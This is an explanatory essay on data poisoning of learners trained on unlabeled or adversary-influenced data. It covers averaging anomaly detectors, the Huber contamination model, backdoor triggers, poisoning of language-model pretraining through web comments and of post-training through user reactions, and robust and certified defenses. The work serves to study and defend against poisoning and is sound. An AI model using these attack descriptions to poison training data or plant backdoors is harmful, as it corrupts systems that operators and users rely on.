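# Why Learning from Unlabeled, Adversary-Influenced Data Invites Poisoning

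## Learning without labels, and how attackers reach the data

In supervised learning, every training example comes with a label giving the right answer, such as whether an email is spam. An unsupervised learner gets no labels and looks for structure in the examples themselves, such as groups of similar points or points that lie far from the rest. This is useful when nobody can supply the answers in advance. A company cannot label examples of a network intrusion that no one has invented yet, but it can collect a lot of ordinary traffic and look for anything that differs from it.

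The learner then derives what counts as "ordinary" from the collected data, which strangers can add to in many applications. Data poisoning means adding or altering training data so that the trained system behaves as the attacker wants. According to NIST (2025), the US standards institute, the first known poisoning attack was in 2006 and targeted software that wrote signatures for recognizing internet worms. Researchers have since poisoned spam filters, malware classifiers, image recognition and language-processing systems. All of these attacks exploit an assumption stated in Kloft and Laskov's *Online Anomaly Detection under Adversarial Impact* (2010) that observations may be noisy, but the process that produces them does not work against the learner.

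### A detector that averages

One of the simplest unsupervised learners in security work averages past data and measures how far each new point lies from the average. Suppose it guards a web server. Software first turns each incoming request into a list of numbers, so that similar requests become nearby points in space. (Kloft and Laskov, working with 2,950 normal requests to a real web server, based the numbers on the three-byte sequences in each request.) The detector then computes the center c of the n points it holds:

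c = (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ) / n

When a new request x arrives, the detector compares its distance from the center with a fixed radius r and raises an alarm if

‖x − c‖ > r

Suppose the method measures only the length of each request, with an average of 500 bytes and a radius of 200. A request of 650 bytes passes, and one of 900 bytes raises an alarm. Because the rule doesn't check for harm, a long, innocent request raises an alarm, while a malicious request of typical length passes. The method is therefore useful only if attacks tend to look unusual in whatever it measures.

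Engineers have used this method for intrusion detection, wireless sensor networks and jet engine vibration analysis, according to *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010), which covers the same detector at greater length. The method is fast, and a mathematical device called a kernel lets it draw boundaries far more complicated than a ball. It is useful here mainly because one can work out exactly how an attack affects it, which is much harder to do for a large neural network.

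The detector also has to keep up with the world. A website adds a new page, traffic changes with the time of day, and requests that were rare last year become common. Legitimate change of this kind is drift, and a detector that never retrained would soon raise alarms about ordinary customers. The usual remedy is to rebuild the average from recent data, and the set of recent data in use is the retraining window. If the window holds a fixed number n of points, each new point x pushes out an old one, and the center moves to

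c′ = c + (x − x_old) / n

With n = 1,000, replacing a 450-byte request with a 650-byte one raises the average by 0.2 bytes. Designers can choose to remove the oldest point, a random one, or the one most similar to the new point. They can also subtract the current average instead of a stored point, so the detector doesn't need to store the points. Or they can let the window grow forever and discard nothing, but then each new point counts for less than the one before, and the detector follows drift more and more slowly.

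Some designs retrain only on points that the detector has just accepted as normal. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006), in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, used this rule in their analysis of the averaging detector to stop anyone from feeding it arbitrary data. The rule keeps out a request a million bytes long, but it relies on the same detector that the attacker wants to change.

Other unsupervised methods also take their targets from the data. A clustering method groups similar points, such as malware samples that behave alike, so the incoming points determine both where the groups lie and what belongs to them. Self-supervised learning creates prediction tasks whose answers are already in the data. In pretraining, its first training on a very large text collection, a language model reads part of a passage and predicts the next word. The passage supplies the correct answer without human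 labeling, so whoever wrote the passage also determined what the model learns to predict. Developers then post-train the model on selected examples and on preferences between responses. People do express judgments at this stage, but the developer does not always have reason to trust them.

### What the attacker is after

The vocabulary for these attacks comes largely from a group at Berkeley. In 2006 Barreno and colleagues classified attacks on learning systems in three ways, and Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010) refined the scheme in *The security of machine learning*. An attack is causative if it influences the training data and exploratory if it only probes a trained system for weaknesses. It violates integrity if it gets something harmful accepted, and availability if it stops the system from serving its legitimate users. It may be targeted at one particular input or indiscriminate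 across many. These three distinctions are independent, so there are eight kinds of attack, and poisoning covers the four that are causative.

In an integrity attack on the averaging detector, the attacker wants to later send a request, A, that now lies outside the radius. The attacker first sends a stream of harmless requests on A's side of the center. Each one passes, enters the window and moves the center slightly towards A, until A falls within the radius. The usual measure of progress is displacement, the distance the center has moved towards the target in units of the radius. In the example above, if A is the 900-byte request, the detector accepts it once the average has moved from 500 to 700 bytes, a displacement of one.

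Barreno and colleagues give a more everyday example, in which a spam filter classifies messages only by the words they contain. A spammer plans to send the pitch "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" Before the campaign, the spammer sends an innocuous rearrangement: "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" If the filter retrains on the rearrangement as legitimate mail, it also learns to accept the pitch.

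An availability attack causes the opposite error, raising so many false alarms that the detector becomes worthless. In one simulation, Kloft and Laskov set the radius so that the detector would flag at most one normal point in a thousand. On a server with a million requests a day, that allows up to a thousand false alarms daily. If poisoning multiplies the figure by twenty, the staff will stop reading the alarms or switch the detector off, and every intrusion will then get through. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011) describes the same logic in email, where a user whose filter keeps blocking real messages is likely to disable it and then see the spammer's advertisements. A merchant might also use such an attack to make a rival's customers look like intruders.

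A missed attack and a flood of false alarms can serve the same person, but the second is easier to notice. A successful integrity attack sets off no alarm. An availability attack deliberately causes false alarms, so the operator knows that something is wrong, even without knowing what. An integrity attack can also cause false alarms as a side effect. When the average request length in the example reaches 700 bytes, the detector accepts lengths from 500 to 900. Normal requests shorter than the old average, about half of the normal traffic, then set off the alarm, and an attacker who wants to stay hidden has to avoid causing these false alarms.

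Researchers disagree about which attacks to call availability attacks and which to call integrity attacks. In 2006 Barreno and colleagues counted both false alarms and missed detections towards an availability attack, while the 2010 version of their taxonomy ties it mainly to false alarms. NIST lists the attack on the averaging detector under availability, but Kloft and Laskov, who analyzed it, call it an integrity attack. Their label fits better because the attacker wants the detector to accept one chosen point. Integrity is also the better label for another attack on NIST's availability list, in which an attacker poisons the detector that monitors an industrial plant so that later attacks on the plant go unnoticed.

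A backdoor is a form of integrity attack in which the poisoned system behaves normally until its input contains a trigger that the attacker chose, and then does what the attacker wants. In the first published example, from 2017, researchers added a small patch to some of an image classifier's training images and changed the labels on those images. The classifier learned to assign any picture with the patch to the attacker's category. Other researchers have used sunglasses as the trigger for a face recognition system. The attacker needs access to the training data and, later, to the input that carries the trigger. In between, the backdoor is hard to notice because ordinary test images do not contain the trigger.

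A defender would like some trusted data, meaning data checked by a route that the attacker cannot influence. *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, a survey of poisoning research by Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), lists access to a separate, clean validation set among the factors that determine which defenses are possible. Huang and colleagues describe one defense that uses a small "quiz set" of examples with known answers. The defender trains the system with and without a suspect example and discards the example if it makes the quiz results clearly worse. Secure storage does not make data trusted, because a log file on a server that no intruder can touch may still consist of requests that anyone on the internet could send.

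### An attacker who can only add

That last situation is the standard one in this field. Kloft and Laskov describe the attacker as having "append" permission to the training data but no "write" permission, meaning the attacker can add new points but cannot edit or delete existing ones. In their model, the attacker can watch traffic on its way to a server and send traffic to the same server, but has not broken into it.

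They also assume that this attacker knows the algorithm and the current state of the detector. This follows Kerckhoffs's principle, an old rule of cryptography that a system's security should not depend on keeping its workings secret. Much detection software is public, and someone who watches the same traffic can compute nearly the same average as the detector. But Huang and colleagues warn that assuming an all-knowing attacker makes the analysis overly pessimistic. In their study of network traffic, they compared attackers who knew nothing about current traffic, attackers who could see the link they were using, and attackers who could see the whole network and its future. They included the last type, which is impossible in practice, to find the limits of the attack.

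Their study also gives an example of adding data on a real network. The detector monitored traffic volumes on the links of Abilene, a backbone network, and retrained each week on the previous week's unlabeled measurements. An attacker who planned to flood part of the network later could send meaningless traffic, or chaff, along the same path during the training weeks. The attacker could not delay or discard anyone else's traffic, or falsify the reports that reached the detector. Each data point was the volume of traffic in a slice of time, so the chaff raised the values of points that also included other people's traffic, rather than adding separate points. Huang and colleagues therefore distinguish an attacker who inserts a few points of any kind from one who can alter many points by a limited amount. An attacker who only sends new traffic can be either kind.

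A common way for an attacker to reach a language model's pretraining data is through a web page that accepts comments. Developers collect training text by crawling the web, then use software to strip out menus and other clutter and keep the prose. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) reports that user comments generally sit in the plain text of a page, where a crawler picks them up along with the article. Working with saved pages rather than live sites, the researchers replaced existing comments with short question-and-answer pairs and ran the usual extraction software. Most of the pairs remained in the extracted text. A person who can comment on a news story can therefore add to a training set without access to the company that trains the model.

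Attackers can reach post-training through user feedback. In Meta's chatbot, users could hold a finger on a response and choose a "Love" reaction. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes how developers built a training set of a million examples from responses with and without that reaction. They used it to train a reward model, a second model that scores responses and steers the chatbot towards those that users would love. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a production system that uses feedback less directly, with models of users' thumbs-up signals helping to rank candidate responses for training. A reaction is a kind of label, but attackers can leave reactions just as other users can. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) study an attacker who can only write prompts and vote on responses, as an ordinary user would.

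### The contamination model

Statisticians have a compact description of data that comes partly from an adversary, which Peter Huber introduced in 1964. Most of what the learner receives comes from legitimate sources, a certain fraction comes from the attacker, and the learner gets the mixture. In symbols:

M = (1 − ε)P + εQ

Legitimate data follows the clean distribution P. The attacker's data follows a distribution Q, which the attacker may choose freely. The poison share ε is the fraction of the data that the attacker supplies. The learner sees data from a mixture M, in which each point comes from P with probability 1 − ε and from Q with probability ε.

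Suppose that 70 percent of legitimate requests to a server are page views and 30 percent are logins. An attacker supplies 10 percent of the total traffic, half of it page views and half file uploads. The learner then sees 68 percent page views, 27 percent logins and 5 percent uploads. Because ε is a share of the data rather than of the users, one attacker who sends many requests can produce a larger ε than a thousand who send almost none. Drift also fits the formula, as a change in P.

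Huber's adversary is fairly weak. *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics* (Kamath, 2024) contrasts it with a stronger one who inspects the clean sample and then replaces any points they choose, up to a fixed fraction. *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (2019) classifies such adversaries by whether they can see the clean data before they act and whether they can add points, remove them or both. The append-only attacker falls between Huber's adversary and the stronger one, because they can see the clean data and adapt to it but can't remove any of it. The formula also describes a single batch of data. A detector that retrains every week has a new M each week, and the attacker can choose the next Q after seeing what the last one did.

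## The case that the exposure is built in

On one view, careful engineering cannot stop strangers from influencing an unsupervised learner, because they do it through the same data that makes the learner useful. The argument has three premises: the learner has only the data from which to learn what is normal, it has to keep learning from data that attackers can shape, and legitimate changes in that data look like contamination. If all three hold, an attacker who supplies part of the data can change what the learner treats as normal, and the operator cannot discover this by studying the data. The premises come mostly from intrusion detection researchers, and the first also has a short mathematical proof.

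### The shortage of clean data

In 1987 Dorothy Denning proposed that software could detect break-ins because exploiting a system means using it abnormally. Such a detector needs a record of normal use, and if that record already contains attacks, the detector learns them as normal. In *Challenging the Anomaly Detection Paradigm*, Gates and Taylor (2006) reviewed the research that followed Denning and listed "attack-free data is available" among nine assumptions that researchers made, often without stating them. *Outside the Closed World* (Sommer and Paxson, 2010), a critique of machine learning in intrusion detection, lists the difficulty of finding attack-free training data among the field's known problems. It also mentions a resulting problem, that attackers can gradually teach a system to accept malicious activity as benign.

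Gates and Taylor describe several ways researchers have worked around the shortage. Many teams used simulated traffic from MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which contained no attacks except those its makers had added and labeled. But a detector trained on this traffic works well only if the simulation resembles the network it will protect. Another team kept only the connections that fitted patterns found on three different days, assuming that ordinary behavior recurs and attacks don't. An attacker could get past this filter by sending the same traffic on all three days. A third team sorted traffic into clusters and treated the smallest ones as attacks, since attacks should be rare. This method misclassifies rare but legitimate activity, and an attacker can evade it by sending more traffic. All of these methods substitute an assumption for the missing data, and in the last two the assumption is about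 how attackers behave, which they can change.

Even someone who understood every packet could not always tell which ones were malicious, because that can depend on the site's policy. Gates and Taylor give the example of peer-to-peer services, which a military site might forbid and treat as an attack while a university regards them as normal. The traffic could be identical at both sites, so a detector cannot learn the policy from it.

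### Why the data cannot settle the question

The contamination model, M = (1 − ε)P + εQ, makes it possible to prove the first premise. Even with enough data to determine M exactly, and given the poison share ε, a learner cannot in general recover the clean distribution P.

The proof needs a measure of how far apart two distributions are. Their total variation distance is the largest gap between the probabilities that they give to the same set of outcomes S:

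d(P₁, P₂) = max over S of |P₁(S) − P₂(S)|

If logins make up 30 percent of requests under P₁ and 35 percent under P₂, and the rest are page views under both, the distance is 0.05. Identical distributions have distance 0, and distributions with no outcomes in common have distance 1. Two clean distributions can produce exactly the same M whenever

d(P₁, P₂) ≤ ε / (1 − ε)

The attacker can only add to the clean part, so any M that comes from P₁ must satisfy M(x) ≥ (1 − ε)P₁(x) for every outcome x. This condition is also sufficient. If it holds, the attacker can produce M by choosing Q₁ = [M − (1 − ε)P₁] / ε, which is never negative and sums to 1, as a probability distribution must. Vallinayagam, Pensia and Jog (2026), in *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing*, give this condition as an equivalent definition of the model.

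For the same M to come from P₂ as well, it must be large enough for both:

M(x) ≥ (1 − ε) · max(P₁(x), P₂(x)) for every x

Over all outcomes, the left side sums to 1. The larger of the two probabilities sums to 1 + d, because P₁ contributes 1 and the outcomes where P₂ is larger add an excess of d, so the right side sums to (1 − ε)(1 + d). A suitable M therefore exists exactly when (1 − ε)(1 + d) ≤ 1, which rearranges to d ≤ ε/(1 − ε). If the right side sums to less than 1, the remaining probability can go to any outcome. An attacker with share ε cannot make two distributions look identical if they are further apart than ε/(1 − ε).

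Suppose a server's requests fall into two clusters, A with 95 percent of them and B with 5 percent, and the operator believes that ε is 0.05. In one account of this traffic, only A is normal and the attacker sent all of B. In another, all of M is normal, B is a new legitimate service, and any attacker present is sending the same mixture as everyone else. The two clean distributions, A alone and the 95–5 mixture, are 0.05 apart, which is within the limit of 0.05/0.95, or about 0.053, so both accounts fit the traffic. Accounts in between, in which B is partly service and partly attack, also fit.

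Collecting more requests doesn't help distinguish the two accounts. With a million requests, we could estimate B's share of the traffic to within a few hundredths of a percentage point, but both accounts predict the same share and byte-identical contents for B.

Chen, Gao and Ren (2015), in *Robust Covariance and Scatter Matrix Estimation under Huber's Contamination Model*, used the same threshold to work out how much error poisoning makes unavoidable. When estimating the center of data that follows a bell curve in p dimensions, no method can guarantee a squared error below the larger of p/n and ε², ignoring constants, where n is the number of data points and ε is the poisoned share. The p/n term is ordinary sampling error, which shrinks as data accumulates, but the ε² term does not depend on n. With ten dimensions and a million points, p/n is 0.00001, while a 5 percent poison share gives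 an ε² of 0.0025, which is 250 times larger. Poison can therefore be the main source of error for a learner with a great deal of data, though sampling error outweighs a small amount of poison when data is scarce.

### Why the learner cannot stop

An operator who somehow settled the status of B could freeze the detector to prevent further influence, but it would then stop following drift. Barreno and colleagues wrote in 2006 that a learner of this kind changes by definition, "so an adversary has the opportunity to shape this change," and that gradual attacks may be hard to detect. Huang and colleagues, from the same research group, wrote in 2011 that attackers frequently try to break practitioners' assumptions, including the assumption that the data keeps following one fixed distribution. They wrote that the failure of this assumption gives attackers "ample opportunity for mischief."

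A designer can limit the influence of new data by giving weight to prior beliefs. Barreno and colleagues suggest doing this with regularization, which penalizes the learner for departing from simple or expected answers. But they also describe a tradeoff: relying more on prior knowledge makes a learner less flexible, but "as it incorporates more information from the data ..."

The averaging detector from the earlier example, with its average of 500 bytes and radius of 200, illustrates the trade-off. Suppose the designer now sets the center halfway between the original 500 and the average of recent traffic. An attacker who drags the recent average to 700 bytes moves the center only to 600, so a 900-byte attack request still raises an alarm. To get that request through, the attacker has to drag the recent average to 900. But if honest customers start sending requests that average 700 bytes,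 the center again moves only to 600, and a legitimate 850-byte request raises an alarm that a fully adaptive detector would not have raised. The formula halves the effect of any shift in recent traffic, whether an attacker or honest customers caused it.

This illustrates the third premise. In the contamination model, a new legitimate service changes P and an attack changes Q, but the learner observes only the change in M. Barreno and colleagues hoped that side effects such as drift or unusual patterns in the data might reveal attacks, but left open when they would. Drift alone is poor evidence of an attack, because the detector is retrained to follow drift. The same ambiguity can also build up over many rounds of retraining, when each change is too small to attract attention.

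### An attacker who sees nothing

One could object that a real attacker may not know P, while the proof requires the attacker to choose Q to fit P so that two clean distributions look the same. *Blind Attacks on Machine Learners* (Beatson, Wang and Liu, 2016) studies how much harm an attacker can do without that knowledge.

The paper's attacker never sees the training data, the learner's algorithm or the true distribution, and acts only once. The attacker does know the general family that the true distribution belongs to, for example that it is a bell curve with an unknown center. The learner knows what share of the data is poison and can use any method. In one version, it also knows the exact distribution that the attacker is drawing from. The attacker could be an intruder, but the model also covers a user who feeds an online service made-up data to stop it from working out their income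 or medical history.

One attack spreads fake points evenly over the range of possible values. Beatson and colleagues express the damage as an upper limit on the effective sample size, the number of clean points that would be equally informative. If the range of values has a volume of one, the limit is n(1 − ε)²/ε, where n is the total number of points and ε is the fraction that are poison. With 10,000 points of which 80 percent are poison, the learner has 2,000 genuine points but can learn no more than it would from 500 clean ones, even if it knows exactly how the attacker generated the rest. When less than half the data is poison, the limit exceeds the number of genuine points and is therefore uninformative.

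In the other attack, imitation, the attacker draws points from another distribution in the same family, and the learner does not know which one. If half the data is poison, the learner sees an equal mixture of two plausible distributions and cannot tell which is real. Beatson and colleagues prove that an attacker can make it impossible to tell at any poison share of one half or more. The formula from the earlier proof gives the same boundary, because at ε = 0.5 the ratio ε/(1 − ε) reaches 1, the largest possible distance between two distributions.

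For smaller shares, their limit on the effective sample size under imitation is n(1 − 2ε)²/ε. At 40 percent poison, 10,000 points are worth at most 1,000 clean ones, although 6,000 are genuine. But the limit falls below n only when more than a quarter of the data is poison. A NIPS reviewer of *Blind Attacks on Machine Learners* (2016) raised this as a possible mistake in a published review, because at 10 percent poison the formula seems to make the training set 6.4 times larger. A limit above n is not necessarily wrong, but it is uninformative, so the result does not guarantee any harm at the 5 percent share in the two-cluster example. Most of the poison shares that worry operators are also small. Beatson and colleagues say that their bounds may not be tight, so a blind attacker might do more damage than the formulas guarantee.

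Some practical evidence suggests that attackers with little knowledge can succeed with lower shares of poisoned data. Huang and colleagues describe an attack on the SpamBayes email filter by someone who may know only what language the victim writes in. The attacker sends emails containing a whole dictionary. Once the filter has trained on these messages as spam, it associates ordinary words with spam and starts blocking real mail. The researchers tested poison shares of up to 10 percent and found the attack highly effective at small ones. However, SpamBayes learns from labeled mail, so the experiment is evidence about uninformed attackers rather than about learning without labels.

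More recently, Vallinayagam and colleagues analyzed a learner that has to decide which of two known distributions its data came from. They measured an attack by how many data points the learner then needs. An attacker who knows the clean distribution but hasn't seen the learner's data has almost the same power as one who sees the whole dataset before acting, in that a slightly larger poison share makes up for the difference. Up to a constant factor in the number of points, an attacker who can only add data, but has twice the poison share, does at least as much damage as one who can alter the data freely. In this problem, then, hiding the data from attackers or preventing them from deleting it would not help the defender much.

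### How large the ambiguity is

The proof shows that several accounts of the same data can be correct, but the range of accounts depends on ε. The limit ε/(1 − ε) is about 0.01 for a poison share of 1 percent, 0.25 for 20 percent and 1 for 50 percent. If the operator in the two-cluster example knew that attackers supplied at most 2 percent of the traffic, the operator could conclude that at least three-fifths of B was legitimate.

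That operator would need evidence beyond the traffic itself to believe the 2 percent. With no limit on ε, the attacker might even have sent all of A, leaving B as the only genuine traffic. Small errors in ε can also matter a lot. Vallinayagam and colleagues constructed cases in which a standard test, tuned to a poison share only slightly below the true one, ends up no better than guessing as the data grows.

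Two clean distributions can also be a small distance apart and still differ greatly in practice. If requests in A are 500 bytes long and those in B are 900, counting B as normal raises the average to 520. If those in B are 100,000 bytes long, it raises the average to 5,475, although the total variation distance is 0.05 in both cases. The operator can rule out the second possibility only by knowing something about the shape of normal traffic. Suppose they know that lengths follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 100 bytes. Then two candidates for the clean distribution can be confused at a 5 percent poison share only if their averages are within about 13 bytes of each other, a small fraction of the detector's 200-byte radius. Robust estimators, which are designed to tolerate some contamination, rely on such assumptions.

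The first premise describes what the learner has received, and an operator can often give it more. Barreno and colleagues themselves observe that the more a defender knows about the distribution of the training data, the less an attacker can do. Trusted data would provide such knowledge, but it is simpler to ask the people who run the website whether they have just launched a new service. If they have, and its requests look like those in B, the operator can rule out the explanation that only A is normal, though an attacker could still be sending some of the requests in B.

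## The case that the exposure can be bounded

The proof that the data cannot identify the clean distribution also bounds the uncertainty, because the learner can rule out any candidate further than ε/(1 − ε) from the true distribution. On this view, a designer should choose a method that gives no small group of points much influence, then work out the most harm an attacker who controls a given share of the data can do. Neither step needs labels, and statisticians were already doing both in the 1960s.

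### Limiting the pull of each point

The farther a point is from the rest, the more it shifts the average, so a single point can shift it by any amount. If 99 requests are 500 bytes long and one is a million, the mean is 10,495 bytes. The median, which is the middle value in order of length, is still 500. The trimmed mean, which drops a fixed share of points from each end and averages the rest, is also 500.

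An estimator's breakdown point is the smallest share of bad data that can push its answer arbitrarily far. *On (in)consistency of M-estimators under contamination* (2025) gives the version that Donoho and Huber published in 1983. Take a sample X of good observations and add a set Y of arbitrary values, which makes up a share ε of the combined sample. For an estimator T, the breakdown point ε* is the smallest ε for which

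sup over Y of |T(X ∪ Y) − T(X)| = ∞

One bad value can ruin the mean of n points, so its breakdown point is 1/n, the lowest possible. *Multidimensional trimming based on projection depth* gives (k + 1)/n for a trimmed mean that drops k points at each end, so dropping five of 100 points from each end protects against five bad points but not six. The median has a breakdown point of one half, which *Robust machine learning by median-of-means* (2017) describes as the best possible for an estimator that shifts along with the data. An attacker who controls half the data can use the imitation attack to move the answer any distance, for example by copying the genuine requests and adding a million bytes to each. The shift requirement excludes estimators that ignore the data, such as one that always returns 500 and so never breaks down.

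Operators also care about smaller shifts. The maximum bias is the largest error that a given share of poisoned data can cause, and Adrover and Ruiz (2025), in *Bias robustness of depth estimators in multivariate settings*, credit Huber with showing in 1964 that the median minimizes it. If the clean data follow a bell curve, the attacker does best by placing every poisoned point above the median. Half of all the data then lies below the new median, and all of that half is clean, so it makes up 0.5/(1 − ε) of the clean data, where ε is the poisoned share. At ε = 0.05 this is 52.6 percent, which puts the new median 0.066 standard deviations above the true center.

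Suppose again that request lengths follow a bell curve around 500 bytes with a standard deviation of 100. An attacker with 5 percent of the data can move the median by 6.6 bytes, whether the poisoned requests are 600 bytes long or a million. The same attacker can move a trimmed mean that drops 5 percent at each end by about 11 bytes. The integrity attack in the earlier example needs a center of 700 bytes. If the detector uses the mean, an attacker with 5 percent of the data can reach that center by sending requests 4,500 bytes long. If it uses the median, the attacker needs about 49 percent of the data. These figures are for a single round of training, and the attacker gets more chances if the detector retrains every week.

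### What no method can rule out

The remaining 6.6 bytes are not a defect of the median. Consider two bell curves with the same spread, whose centers are δ standard deviations apart. The curves cross halfway between the centers, so they differ most in how much probability they put on one side of the crossing point. Write Φ(z) for the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. One curve puts Φ(δ/2) on that side and the other puts 1 − Φ(δ/2), so their total variation distance is

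d = 2Φ(δ/2) − 1

Setting d equal to the limit of ε/(1 − ε) gives, for ε = 0.05,

2Φ(δ/2) − 1 = 0.0526, so Φ(δ/2) = 0.5263 and δ ≈ 0.13

No method can rule out a shift smaller than about 0.13 standard deviations, which is where the 13 bytes in the earlier example come from. If the two candidates are about 13 bytes apart, any single estimate must be at least 6.6 bytes from one of them, and the median's worst error equals this minimum. The limit rises to 0.64 standard deviations when 20 percent of the data is poisoned and to 1.9 when 40 percent is.

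The calculation also holds for many measurements at once. *RoPoLL* (2026), which concerns panels of language models acting as judges, uses the same two-curve argument and notes that the distance between two such distributions depends only on how far apart their centers are, not on the number of dimensions. More measurements per request therefore don't increase the unavoidable error, but they make it much harder to find a method whose error is that small.

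### Many measurements at once

Suppose the software measures 10,000 things about each request, each with a standard deviation of 1. A typical clean request lies about √10,000 = 100 units from the center, because many small deviations add up. An attacker who controls 5 percent of the data can place every poisoned point 100 units away in the same direction and move the mean by 5 units. A filter based on distance from the center can't separate these points from ordinary requests, which are just as far away.

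Taking the median of each measurement separately doesn't help. If each poisoned point is 1 unit too high on all 10,000 measurements, it lies 100 units away, and each median moves by 0.066. Together the medians move by 6.6 units, which is further than the mean moves. Tukey's median avoids this by choosing a point that lies deep in the data from every direction. Its error does not grow with the number of dimensions, but according to *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, computing it is NP-hard in general, so a fast method is unlikely to exist.

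In *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability* (2016), Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues gave a fast way to estimate the mean of poisoned data. It relies on the fact that poison which shifts the mean also raises the variance in the direction of the shift. Suppose clean points have a standard deviation of 1 in that direction and the poisoned points lie 100 units out. In general, to move the mean by δ, a poison share ε must lie about δ/ε out on average, which adds about δ²/ε to the variance. With 5 percent poison, a shift of half a unit adds about 5 to the clean variance of 1. A shift of a tenth of a unit adds only 0.2 and may go unnoticed, but it also does little harm.

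The algorithm, which its inventors call a filter, works as follows:

1. Compute the mean of the data and find the direction in which the data varies most.
2. If the variance there is close to what clean data would have, return the mean.
3. Otherwise, measure how far out each point lies along that direction, remove the extreme ones and start again.

Each pass discards some clean points, but the selection rule ensures that it removes more poison than clean data. The filter can leave some poison behind. Poisoned points scattered in random directions may be impossible to tell from clean ones, but their effects on the mean largely cancel. For clean data with tails no heavier than a bell curve's, the final error is proportional to ε√log(1/ε), regardless of the number of dimensions.

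The method needs a lot of data, on the order of d/ε² points for d dimensions, which is four million in this example. The designer also has to know roughly how much the clean data varies. *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* (2017) adapted the filter for practical use, and *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Gaussians with Huber Contamination* (2023) made it faster and reduced the error for bell-shaped data to the order of ε, the best possible. In both, if no direction has unusual variance, any remaining poison is guaranteed to have barely moved the mean.

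### When most of the data is poison

Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2016), in *Learning from Untrusted Data*, studied learning when an attacker supplies more than half the data. The learner cannot give one reliable answer, but it can often return a short list of candidates, at least one of which is close to the truth. Problems that allow this are called list-decodable. Poison that resembles the genuine data can bias the answer only a little, and poison that looks very different tends to form its own clusters. If at least 20 percent of the data is genuine, at most five separate clusters can be large enough to be the genuine one, so the list can stay short.

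For the mean, the best candidate is off by roughly σ/√α, where α is the fraction of the data that is genuine and σ is an upper bound on the clean data's standard deviation in any direction. With α = 0.2, this error is more than two standard deviations. It would exceed the detector's radius in the one-dimensional example, but it is small in 10,000 dimensions, where a typical request lies 100 standard deviations from the center.

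Choosing from the list requires outside information. Charikar and colleagues expect a small set of verified points to be enough, because the number needed grows only logarithmically with the list's length. This is the general argument for trusted data. An operator can use a few requests of known origin to tell which of two equally large clusters is the website's real traffic, and so could collect mostly cheap, unchecked data and spend a little on verification.

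However, the verified points have to be a random sample of the genuine data, and small samples often miss rare cases. If a new service accounts for 5 percent of genuine requests, ten verified requests have a 60 percent chance of including none from it.

### Guarantees for real datasets

*Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017) was an early attempt to work out how a particular classifier will perform on particular data, which theorems about bell curves don't show. It studies a defender who filters outliers from labeled data, discarding points too far from the center of their own class, and then trains a linear classifier on the rest. For a given dataset, the paper's algorithm computes an approximate upper limit on the damage from any attack, along with an actual attack to compare with it. It does this by repeatedly finding the most damaging point that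 the filter would let through, then adjusting the classifier in response.

Steinhardt and colleagues first gave the filter the true class centers, which a defender could approximate with trusted data. On 13,007 images of handwritten 1s and 7s, they added poison equal to 30 percent of the clean data, or 23 percent of the total. No attack they tried pushed the error rate above 4 percent. A classifier that sorted IMDB reviews into positive and negative was much more vulnerable. Adding 3 percent poison raised its test error from 12 to 23 percent, even though the filter still had the true centers. The reviews contained 89,527 distinct words, most of them irrelevant to whether a review was positive, and they concluded that this let an attacker write harmful reviews that the filter would accept. Their filter did not check for directions of unusual variance.

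They then fitted the filter on the poisoned data. They could still certify the digit classifier when the added poison was at most 5 percent of the clean data, but at 30 percent an attack raised its error to 40 percent. The poison had moved the estimated class centers, which shifted the range of points the filter accepted. An unsupervised learner without trusted data has to fit its filter on data that may be poisoned, so it also needs a robust estimate of the center. Computing the certificates also requires the clean data, so they are useful for testing a design but do not guarantee that a deployed system is safe.

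Later researchers changed the training procedure to get a guarantee for each prediction. In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, Levine and Feizi (2020) split the training data into parts, train a separate model on each and let the models vote. A fixed rule assigns each example to a part by its content alone, so an inserted example can affect only one model. At worst, that model switches its vote from the winning class to the runner-up, which narrows the lead by two. If the winning class leads by 21 votes, ten insertions cannot change the result, whatever their content or labels.

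This guarantee covered more than 500 insertions for at least half of the test images of handwritten digits, but only nine for at least half of those in CIFAR-10, a harder set of small color photographs. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) increased the share of images with a guarantee by at most 3 to 5 percentage points.

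Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, extended the voting method to language models. They divided 50,000 examples of software-tool use among 500 copies of a small model and fine-tuned each copy on its 100 examples. For the median test case, an attacker would have to poison at least 249 examples, or 0.5 percent, to make the system call a different tool. The system chose the right tool 67 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent before fine-tuning, so many of the protected answers could still be wrong. Running all 500 models in turn on one graphics processor took 150 seconds per answer, compared with 0.3 seconds for one model. The guarantee also does not cover poison in the earlier training of the pretrained model from which all the copies started.

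Worst-case guarantees tend to understate how much splitting the data among models protects against poisoning. Ghitu and Wicker tested existing attacks that poisoned 10 percent of the preference data. Splitting the data among just 20 models cut the highest success rates from over 40 percent to below 6 percent.

*A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026) also covers backdoors, provided the attacker can make only limited changes to each training image and to the later test image. Its method trains thousands of models on random samples of the data with noise added. On handwritten 1s and 7s with 2 percent of the training images poisoned, the system provably classified over 45 percent of test images correctly under any such attack. An earlier method gave no useful guarantee above 0.5 percent poison. But a program that ignored its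 training data and always answered "1" would be right about half the time, however much of that data was poisoned.

Not every certificate requires a vote. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) certifies standard training procedures without modifying them.

### What the bounds assume

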